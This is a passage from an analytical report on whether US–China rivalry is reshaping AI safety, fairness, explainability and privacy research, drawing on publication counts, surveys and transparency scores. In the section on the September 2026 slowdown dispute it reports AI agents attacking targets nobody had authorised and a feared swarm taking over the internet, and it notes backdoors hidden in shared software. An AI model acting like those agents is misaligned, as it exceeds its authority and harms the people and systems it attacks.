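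Most arguments about what fairness means fall outside ETO's definition, and public policy papers are less likely to qualify than engineering papers. The count is therefore a reasonable guide to work on reliability, explanation and the technical side of bias, but a poor one to data protection and the rest of accountability research.

### Safety's share of AI research

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety papers from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI papers. A year later, ETO counted about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, again roughly 2%. The similar shares may suggest that safety research only kept pace with the rest of the field.

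That conclusion is wrong because each figure is a six-year average and the two periods share five years. ETO's *The state of global AI research* gives a better comparison. Between 2017 and 2022, AI research grew by 121% and safety research by 315%, so safety's share of the total grew by a factor of 4.15/2.21, or about 1.9. A share that rose from 1.3% to 2.5% over those years would still average about 2%.

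In the five years after China published its national AI plan, safety research grew both in volume and as a share of AI research. It kept growing after the United States restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, with the Emerging Technology Observatory finding an especially large jump in 2023.

ETO's latest table, for 2019 to 2024, divides the papers by country. These are the five largest producers:

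| Country | Safety papers, 2019–2024 | Growth | Share of the world's safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 21% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 12% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 4% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% | 4% |

The percentages don't show how many papers each country published per year. If output grew at a steady rate in both countries, American researchers went from about 1,500 safety papers in 2019 to 2,500 in 2024, and Chinese researchers from about 460 to 2,100. China would then have increased its yearly output by more papers than the United States did, and nearly caught up.

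Safety's share of a country's AI research rose only if safety research grew faster than the rest of the country's AI research. In China, all AI research would have had to grow by more than 365% for safety's share to fall. That is three times the growth of AI research worldwide between 2017 and 2022, so a falling share is unlikely.

The American case is less clear. American AI safety research grew by 66%, the slowest rate among ETO's ten leading countries, but it lost share only if American AI research as a whole grew faster than that, which it may not have. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) found that the combined share of the United States and the European Union in the world's AI papers fell from over 57% in 2000 to under 25% in 2025, while China's rose from under 5% to nearly 36%.

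In these figures, safety research grew faster in China than in any other leading country except India. That doesn't fit well with the idea that the race is taking resources from safety research everywhere, since growth should then have slowed in both of the main rivals, China and the United States. At most, the figures leave open the possibility that this is happening in the United States.

### Why the American share seems to halve

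ETO's three releases put the American share of safety papers at 40%, then 30%, then 21%. Anyone who lined these up would see the United States abandoning the subject in two years, but the numbers of papers behind the percentages make no sense as a trend:

| Period covered | American share | American papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | About 12,000 |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | About 13,500 |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 11,829 |

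Each release replaces an early year with a recent one. American output was growing, so the total should have risen every time, but it fell by almost 1,700 in the last release.

The likely reason is that ETO changed its data. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that ETO corrected its records of where authors work, adding more than 3.5 million country affiliations, and warns that some counts had gone down. ETO also changed how it assigns papers to subjects and removed a commercial source, losing roughly 7% of its publications. Growth rates within one release are safe to use, but comparisons between releases are not.

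ETO's counts leave out articles that appear only in Chinese, so they understate Chinese research. They may also overstate its growth if Chinese scientists now publish in English work they would once have published in Chinese. Concordia AI's separate count of Chinese papers on advanced AI also rose steeply, so a switch to English probably does not explain all of the growth.

### Fairness, explainability and privacy at the main conferences

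Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) searches the papers accepted at six leading conferences for keywords on "responsible AI", its umbrella term for safety, fairness, privacy and openness. Four of the conferences cover AI in general (AAAI, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and two specialise in ethics and accountability (AIES and FAccT). The table combines the yearly counts from Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, with the latest ones from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Some papers cover more than one topic, so the topic counts add up to more than the total.

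| Year | Fairness and bias | Transparency and explainability | Privacy and data governance | Security and safety | All responsible-AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 57 | 89 | 39 | 162 | 329 |
| 2020 | 98 | 134 | 124 | 168 | 489 |
| 2021 | 150 | 189 | 150 | 215 | 644 |
| 2022 | 169 | 231 | 92 | 285 | 696 |
| 2023 | 212 | 393 | 213 | 276 | 992 |
| 2024 | 408 | 355 | 186 | 521 | 1,278 |
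| 2025 | 462 | 405 | 248 | 641 | 1,521 |

Between 2022 and 2025, security and safety stayed at about 37% of the topic counts, while fairness rose from 22% to 26%. If rivalry favours research that helps a state compete, security should have gained share and fairness should have lost it. Explainability fell from 30% to 23%, although the American, Chinese and British governments were all asking for it.

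The trend for privacy depends on the starting year. Privacy's share rose from 12% to 14% measured from 2022, when few privacy papers appeared, but fell from 19% to 14% measured from 2023. The numbers are so small that one unusual year can reverse the trend.

The keywords also cannot separate explanations for engineers from explanations for people affected by a decision, the distinction that matters most to the argument. It is too early to see the effects of the American government's actions in 2025, because researchers submitted most of that year's papers before NSF cancelled grants in April or within a few months afterward. Research that lost its funding then would be missing from the 2026 and 2027 conferences.

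Measured against everything the conferences accept, responsible AI has barely moved. HAI found that it made up about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025 and described this proportion as flat since 2019. The average conceals large swings:

| Conference | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 13.8% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| ICML | 3.4% | 8.2% | 7.7% |

NeurIPS papers alone suggest that safety research is being squeezed, while ICML papers alone suggest that it is booming. In the narrower 2026 conference count, which leaves out fairness and explainable AI, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 8.3% in 2026. Research on keeping advanced AI under control therefore grew rapidly while the two powers were competing hardest.

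HAI's count of responsible-AI papers from the United States fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while its count for China rose from 322 to 812. If American output did halve in a year, that is the strongest sign of a shift in any publication count. But there are reasons to doubt it. Reuel had given the two countries 669 and 268 papers for 2024, and HAI later raised both figures by about a fifth without changing the world total of 1,278, so the way it assigns papers to countries must have changed. The American grant cancellations also came too late to explain much of the fall. The result needs to be checked against another year of data or a separate count before anyone relies on it.

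The mix of topics found in responsible-AI research depends heavily on the search method. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024) identified 1,747 responsible-AI papers by comparing abstracts with keywords from the US standards agency NIST and dropping papers with few citations. Privacy made up 31% of them, twice its share in HAI's 2025 figures. Fairness made up 32%, accountability 18% and explainability 13%. A trend is therefore unreliable unless the search method stays the same throughout.

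Accountability research is the hardest to trace, since HAI does not count it separately. One small part of it looks at what companies do, for example by interviewing their engineers about how they check for bias. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) found 161 such studies, including 2 from 2019, 21 from 2022, and 21 from the first eight months of 2025. This work has continued, but it can't be used to compare the two rivals, because about 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia.

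### What companies study

Companies built more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so their research choices matter more than their paper counts suggest. The ten companies with the most safety papers in ETO's latest table contributed to fewer than 1,800 of roughly 56,000 safety papers, or about 3%.

OpenAI and Anthropic are not among those ten, though both are well known for safety research. They publish much of it on their own websites, which academic databases cover poorly. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAlex, a large public index of research, contained no papers from Anthropic. They added the missing work by hand and then compared five American companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities.

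Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety or reliability and sort them into eight topics. They divided credit by author, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the six universities. So these companies were not neglecting safety in general, but they concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. Their work on bias dwindled until, according to Strauss and colleagues, only academics paid attention to it.

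A keyword search of titles and abstracts showed how little the companies wrote about harm once a product is in use:

| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 |

The universities published a little over twice as many generative-AI papers as the companies overall, so a six-to-one ratio on medicine or misinformation reflects more than their larger output. The companies published nearly as many papers on accuracy, the subject in the table that matters most to paying customers. Only 22 of about 5,100 papers covered audits, standards or disclosure, which leaves very little research to draw on for holding anyone to account.

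The study covers only generative AI, so it would miss work on the bias of a simple credit-scoring model, and it includes no Chinese companies for comparison. Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern to commercial incentives and a philosophy focused mainly on extreme future risks. Their explanation does not include rivalry between states.

Companies appear even less interested in responsible AI when the analysis extends beyond the largest laboratories. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 6 million articles and 32 million patent citations, and found that most AI companies did little or no research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI. Those that did covered a narrower range of subjects than academics, and corporate patents rarely built on such research. The patent finding weakens the hope that university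 research on accountability will reach products on its own.

This narrowness predates the sharpest phase of the rivalry. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger and colleagues, 2020), a study of preprints, found that the variety of topics in AI research had stopped growing. Companies specialised in deep learning, which needs a lot of data and computing power, at the expense of other methods and of work on social and ethical effects. The study came out two years before the American chip controls and the release of ChatGPT.

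### What companies guard against

A survey by the consultancy McKinsey, which HAI reproduces, asked organisations that use AI which risks they were actively working to reduce:

| Risk | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers | 55% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 53% | 61% |
| Personal privacy | 46% | 44% |
| Explainability | 26% | 23% |
| Equity and fairness | 29% | 22% |

The survey results fit the predicted pattern better than any count of papers does. Companies put more effort into problems that make AI unreliable or open to attack, and less into problems that mostly hurt other people. But the survey measures business practice, not research, and two years is a short trend. The answers also don't point to rivalry as the cause, since only 12% of respondents considered national security a relevant risk. Businesses such as banks have reason to want accurate and secure software regardless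 of what the US and China do.

Figures on how much AI companies spend on safety are scarce. The best-known one comes from July 2023, when OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI far more capable than people. It broke up the team in May 2024, after the team's two leaders resigned. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products". The episode shows that capability work and products can crowd out a safety team inside a company, but it is only one case, and Leike's complaint was about products rather than competition with China.

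### Why the transparency score fell from 58 to 40

Outsiders need information about a company's models to study them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave each of 13 companies a point for every item it disclosed from a list of 100, such as where its training data came from, how much energy training used, and whether outsiders had tested the model for risks. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

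Six companies lost the following numbers of points:

- Mistral: 37
- Meta: 29
- OpenAI: 14
- Google: 6
- Anthropic: 5
- Amazon: 2

The fall in scores exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the test. Of the 100 items, 55 were new, 36 were revised, and only 9 stayed the same. Many items became stricter. A company could once earn a point by stating that its language model could generate text, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. The index also included Chinese companies for the first time.

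The number of companies that submitted reports about themselves also fell, from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. The 2024 reports disclosed previously non-public information on an average of 16.6 items each. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gathered what they could about the six companies that didn't submit reports. A company that declines to report is being less open, but its lower score partly reflects how well outsiders could search for information about it.

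Some of the decline is still real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli company and one of the highest scorers, published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. According to Fudan University's *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), a summary of the AI Index, 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code.

The companies most involved in the rivalry between states were not unusually secretive, which is some evidence against rivalry as a cause of secrecy. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba all had openness scores in the middle group. Two American companies, IBM and Elon Musk's xAI, scored 95 and 14. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than those that sell to consumers. Wan and colleagues concluded that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about openness,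 not a pressure that acts on all of them. A general pressure could still have lowered every score a little, which a single year's ranking would not reveal.

### The research nobody publishes

Companies also appear to be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest that DeepMind may be withholding results from competitors, and that its change from a pure research laboratory to the developer of the Gemini models may also have contributed. Hung writes that across the United States, scientists have moved from universities to companies whose work is less likely to appear in publication databases. Part of the American decline in publication counts may therefore reflect research moving out of public view.

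Companies probably keep some kinds of research secret more than others. If a company tests whether its hiring software rejects more women than men and finds that it does, publishing the result would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue. If the same company finds a way to make its model obey instructions more reliably, publishing would do it little harm and may attract customers and staff. Work on bias and privacy leaks is therefore more likely than alignment work to go unpublished, and companies may do more research on bias than the near absence of company papers on it suggests.

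The difference hardly matters to the people such a tool turns down, because they cannot use a test they never see. Independent researchers cannot repeat it either. Strauss and colleagues argue that outside researchers need access to companies' records of how their models behave with real users, with legal protection for companies that share them. Without that access, university researchers can keep publishing more papers on fairness every year while knowing less and less about the systems people actually use.

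## Is rivalry between states the cause?

Rivalry is the best explanation for only some of the changes, such as the growth in Chinese research on doing AI with fewer chips and the American government's tests of DeepSeek's models. Domestic politics is a better explanation for the American cuts to research on bias, and companies neglected that research before the rivalry became intense. Studies of tension between the United States and China come closest to showing cause and effect, but they provide more evidence about whom scientists work with than about what scientists study.

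### Four other explanations

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts |
|---|---|
| Competition between companies | Change starts inside companies, in every country, and favours whatever customers pay for |
| The US campaign against diversity programmes | From January 2025, American research on bias shrinks in every subject, while work on privacy and explainability carries on |
| General budget cutting | All subjects shrink at about the same rate, including AI |
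| Research fashion after ChatGPT | From 2023, researchers everywhere move towards large language models, even in countries with no part in the rivalry |

Company research closely matches the first pattern. AI research was already narrowing towards deep learning before the chip controls. The leading American companies publish nearly as much as universities on accuracy but very little on bias. Few of the organisations that McKinsey surveyed considered national security a relevant risk. Competition for customers could produce all of this even without rivalry with China. It can't directly explain what NSF or NIST ask researchers to do, because neither agency competes for customers, though companies may influence both by lobbying.

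Domestic politics is the strongest alternative explanation for the American government's retreat from accountability research. When NSF cancelled grants in April 2025, science education lost the most, and few of those projects were relevant to competition with China. NSF continued to fund privacy research. In its Action Plan, the White House proposed removing diversity and climate change from NIST's risk guide, a combination that follows American party lines more closely than the needs of an AI race. An administration with the same views and no Chinese rival would probably have cancelled most of the same grants.

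This explanation works less well outside the United States. Britain took bias out of its AI institute's remit a few weeks after Trump returned to office, although the British government was not campaigning against diversity programmes. Ministers may have wanted to stay close to Washington, in which case American politics affected British research through the alliance.

A desire to cut spending explains the size of the White House's budget requests better than how they divide money among fields. The administration wanted to cut even quantum research, which it calls a priority. But in fiscal 2025, when Congress kept NSF's main research account level, the agency still shifted money from social science to AI, which a desire to save money can't explain.

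Enthusiasm for language models best explains the growth of safety research. Safety's share of papers at the leading machine-learning conferences rose steeply after 2022, as language models took over the field. ETO's figures count against this explanation, though, because safety's share of all AI papers had already nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022. Enthusiasm for chatbots also doesn't explain why NIST dropped fairness from the skills it wanted from its research partners.

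Several causes could operate at once. A White House that wanted to shrink NSF still had to choose what to spare, and its belief that AI would decide the contest with China is a plausible reason for sparing AI. Rivalry would then explain which field it spared, while the overall size of the cuts it wanted would come from its aim of reducing spending.

### Who benefits from the idea of a race?

In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which sells data and AI services to the US military. The advertisement opens Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge specialist in the risks of AI. The article argues that technology companies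 spread the idea of a race because it helps them win contracts and avoid regulation. Its examples include:

- **Facebook.** In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of its users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors.
- **Defence contractors.** Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. Its yearly request for AI, about $800 million in 2021, more than doubled by 2024. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.
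- **Investors.** In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

The companies won these contracts in the same years they were lobbying, but that does not show that lobbying produced them, since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy software. Some people who spread the idea of a race also had little to gain financially. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy funded two research organisations, CSET and RAND, that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's own main funder. It also supports a great deal of AI safety research, so belief in a race does not necessarily turn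 people against such research.

A sceptic could add that successive presidents drew opposite lessons from the same idea. Biden's officials used it to justify restricting exports, while Trump's used it to justify removing rules at home. If the same belief can support both policies, something else must explain the choice between them.

The belief may also misdescribe China. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing along other lines of progress because of the limits on their industry and Beijing's goals. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, a discussion from June 2026, also starts from the two countries' different strategies. Some figures in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) fit this view. The White House estimates that the United States has 74% of the world's computing power. Chinese models can do about 75% of the engineering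 tasks that one measurement firm tracks, at around a fifth of the cost of American models, and they made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025. A country competing on price and wide use would fund efficiency before it funded the largest possible model.

Even so, a mistaken belief can change research, because funding depends on what officials think, as it did when the United States hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany. The stronger objection is that officials or companies might only use the belief to justify decisions they had already made. Facebook had good commercial reasons to oppose privacy rules in 2018, and would probably have used another argument if it could not have cited competition from China.

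If officials sincerely fear China, better information about Chinese research could change what they fund. If companies use China mainly as an argument, better information would change little, and competition between companies would be the deeper cause. The sceptics have shown that companies had a motive to exaggerate, but not that officials would have made the same decisions without the argument.

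### The September 2026 dispute over slowing AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons, neither of which had to do with China. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

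He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Kumari reports that Amodei accepts that companies in democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows, because a longer delay would let Chinese projects overtake them. If the lead were six months, they could spend at most about six extra months on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a similar rule, in which the size of a leader's advantage limits its precautions. Amodei therefore also wants the United States to widen the lead by restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stopping smuggling and preventing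 the theft of models.

The next day, Trump rejected a slowdown. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him as telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way". He also said critics were predicting things that would not happen. On 14 September he called the warnings a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His former AI adviser David Sacks said Amodei's plan smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer ones.

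Chinese officials and newspapers treated the proposal as a way to hold China back. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that the state-run China Daily wrote that the American companies wanted to slow China down, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

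But Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, did warn of AI's dangers in an essay on 13 September. He wrote that AI in foreign hands could find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure, and he accused foreign spies of using AI to collect citizens' personal information. Both his essay and the American programme that keeps sensitive records from foreign adversaries treat data protection as defence against a rival state.

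Everyone in the exchange cited rivalry, but Amodei used it to argue for a limited slowdown, Trump to argue against any slowdown, and Chinese state media to argue for distrusting the plan. Mentioning China therefore doesn't show that rivalry determined a speaker's position. Trump also gave other reasons and might have opposed regulation without a rival. Amodei's remarks are somewhat stronger evidence, because he wanted a slowdown and admitted that the rivalry restricted it. However, he runs a company that would gain from controls on its Chinese competitors, so he is not a neutral source on the danger from China.

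The dispute was about speed, which is only indirectly connected to research topics. Amodei argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how powerful AI might go wrong, but that researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two of work on alignment. A successful slowdown could therefore help alignment research a lot but do very little for people who audit lending software.

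### What the tension did to scientists

The best evidence of cause and effect comes from American investigations of scientists with links to China. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against the theft of trade secrets and research. Also in 2018, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating foreign influence on the scientists it funds.

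Jia, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, studied the NIH investigations using publication records from 2010 to 2021. In the working paper of the same title, they drew on more than 113,000 scientists to compare those who had previously worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other foreign countries. Counting papers before and after 2018 would not have separated the effect of the investigations from that of everything else that happened in those years.

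Suppose scientists with Chinese partners went from 10 papers each to 9, while scientists with other foreign partners went from 10 to 10.5. The first group's output fell by only 1 paper per scientist, but it ended up 1.5 papers lower than the second group's trend suggests it would have been.

The scientists with Chinese partners became less productive by comparison, especially when the researchers took citations into account. The Oregon television station KTVZ reported that the impact of their work fell by 10%. The decline was larger in fields that had received more NIH money and had more collaboration with China, as one would expect if the investigations were responsible. The later years are harder to interpret because the Covid-19 pandemic may have disrupted work with China more than work with other countries.

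The fall seems to have begun before the pandemic. In the fields that the investigations affected most, the United States and China each published less than the rest of the world in 2019 and 2020, according to *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, from Stanford University's centre on the Chinese economy (SCCEI). *Changes in co-publication patterns* (2022) also dates the drop in joint American and Chinese papers to 2019. Joint papers between China and the European Union fell less, which suggests a political cause.

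In a survey reported by KTVZ, many of the 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities had considered leaving the country or no longer applying for federal grants. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) found that the investigations discouraged engineers and computer scientists in particular from seeking federal money. It also notes that NSF applications fell 17% overall and 28% among Asian American scientists between 2011 and 2020. Most of that period came before the China Initiative, so the investigations can explain only part of the difference.

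An experiment avoids the problem of timing. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed American scientists and policymakers research proposals that differed only in whether a key collaborator worked in China or Germany. Among 1,249 policymakers and foreign policy experts, 28% supported the Chinese collaboration without conditions, compared with 68% for the German one, according to Stanford SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science*. Scientists were also less willing to support the Chinese version, even if they were Asian American or had worked with researchers in China.

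The gap appeared in all four subjects tested (batteries, biotechnology, robotics and environmental science). Environmental research is seldom a military secret, so respondents seem to have reacted more to the country than to the sensitivity of the work. This is strong evidence that rivalry affects judgments about research, although rejecting a project in a survey is easier than turning down a real one.

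Computer science itself looks less affected. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) found that China's international collaboration declined in psychology, nursing, dentistry and neuroscience but not in computer science, physics or engineering. If security rules had driven scientists apart, collaboration should have fallen most in sensitive fields such as computer science. Most of the decline was in the share of China's papers with international coauthors, because Chinese scientists published so many more papers with one another.

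The longest record comes from *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026), which examined almost 2 million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. It compared the number of papers each pair of countries wrote together with the number expected if countries kept their total amounts of collaboration but chose partners at random. American and Chinese researchers wrote more joint papers over time, but from the 2000s onwards they fell increasingly short of the expected number. The China Initiative began more than a decade after this trend did, so it cannot have been the original cause.

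Gallo and colleagues also found that Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while France, Italy, Canada and Japan moved closer to both. So third countries did not all have to choose a side.

All these studies measure output and collaboration far better than choice of topic. A biologist who loses a partner in Shanghai may publish less but keep studying the same protein. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes pivoting as a way for scientists to adapt, but they can adapt to tension without moving from audits to capability research. The investigations could still affect the mix of AI research topics indirectly, because a computer scientist who gives up on federal grants may turn to companies for money, and companies have little interest in paying for studies of bias.

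### When rivalry helps safety research

Fear of a rival can also create demand for safety work. In the same week as Amodei's essay, the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. True or not, the accusation gives American companies a reason to do security research they might otherwise have postponed, on how to detect and prevent such copying.

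Accidents prompted some of the work that might be credited to rivalry. Amodei's main example was an incident involving American companies, and Britain's latest increase in safety funding also followed incidents during testing. Those incidents would have alarmed people without any contest between states. Rivalry probably affects what happens next, including whether a government tells others about the failure. On the Trivium China Podcast, the analyst Kendra Schaefer discussed how a major security incident could change Beijing's attitude to releasing open models. China's handling of Covid-19 suggested that it might close itself off without explaining what had happened. China could then do more safety research while everyone else learned less.

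Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised people from detonating a nuclear weapon. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* uses cases like this to work out which AI research could be safe to share, and identifies four risks:

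- The research may make AI more capable everywhere. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, makes it both safer and more useful.
- It may help the rival catch up.
- It may reveal secrets. Tests of whether a model can help build biological weapons require sensitive knowledge about those weapons.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

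By these standards, two areas look suitable. One is verification, meaning ways of checking that another party is keeping its promises about AI. It resembles the seismology that was funded because of the Cold War. The other is shared protocols, meaning procedures that both sides agree to follow.

Official documents suggest other common interests. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages. It found strong overlap in concerns about reliability and about how much users can find out about a system. Overlap was at least moderate on every major risk except privacy, where it was weak. Data protection therefore seems the least likely of the three kinds of research to gain from cooperation between the two governments.

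The agreement on informing users is more surprising, because a race should make governments less interested in explanations for ordinary people. But Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024 and relied heavily on Biden's order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Their sample also had about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. A comparison of current documents would probably find less agreement on informing users, although it might find more on resistance to attack.

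Talks between the governments could turn such overlaps into joint research, but the two sides want different things from the talks. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked in KPBS's report what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to advanced computing. Amodei lists possible agreements, from bans on particular dangerous uses, to joint tests for severe risks, to limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He thinks a broad limit on progress would be much harder to agree on, because the reward for cheating could be enormous. The narrower agreements need more research on testing and verification, so even modest diplomacy could create work for safety researchers.

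### A study that could settle the question

Anyone who wanted to separate rivalry from the other explanations would need data on individual grants. Budget totals hide topics, and papers can appear years after the decision to fund them. A convincing study would have four parts:

1. Collect AI grants from about 2015 onwards from public funders in several countries, including rejected applications if the funders agree. Without the rejections, researchers can't tell whether officials stopped approving audits or scientists stopped proposing them.
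2. Ask readers to sort the projects by what the researchers would do, without seeing the date or country. They should separate explanations for operators from explanations for people affected, and limits on data from techniques that unlock it. They should also check a sample of the resulting papers, in case applicants changed only their wording.
3. Look for changes after dated events in the rivalry.
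4. Compare these changes with fields and countries that the events should not have affected.

The dates are awkward. The chip controls of October 2022 came less than two months before ChatGPT, and DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump returned to office. A change in grants after either event has at least two obvious causes, so comparisons have to do most of the work. Here is an invented example, with each group starting at 100 grants:

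| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of AI, United States | 100 | 60 |
| Audits of AI, a country outside the rivalry | 100 | 90 |
| Research on bias outside AI, United States | 100 | 80 |
| Research on bias outside AI, a country outside the rivalry | 100 | 100 |

American grants for auditing AI fell by 40. The other country was not in a race and lost 10, so changing fashion could account for 10 of the American losses. American grants for research on bias outside AI, in subjects such as housing, fell by 20, which domestic politics could explain. Rivalry could therefore explain at most the remaining 10. If grants for research on bias outside AI had fallen by 30, there would be no losses left for rivalry to explain.

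The method assumes that the comparison country is outside the rivalry, but few countries with strong AI research are. If fear of falling behind also reduced audits there, the study would wrongly attribute part of rivalry's effect to fashion. Comparing several countries with different levels of involvement in the rivalry would help. Studying a period of better relations would also help, because a shift caused by rivalry should weaken as tension eases, unless it has become self-sustaining, as American electronics did after the war.

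Grants could not be used to study companies, which do most of the research on leading models. Companies' records of staff and computing power would show whether a security scare or a competitor's launch leads them to move people between teams, but companies rarely publish them.

A cheaper first step would be to adapt the experiment by Furnas and colleagues. Researchers could randomly assign officials to read a short account of either China's progress in AI or an unrelated subject, then ask them to divide a fixed budget between interpretability for engineers, audits for discrimination, limits on data collection and research on faster models. If the officials who read about China gave less than the others to audits and limits on data collection, but no less to interpretability, that would directly support the prediction that a race favours research that helps a state compete.
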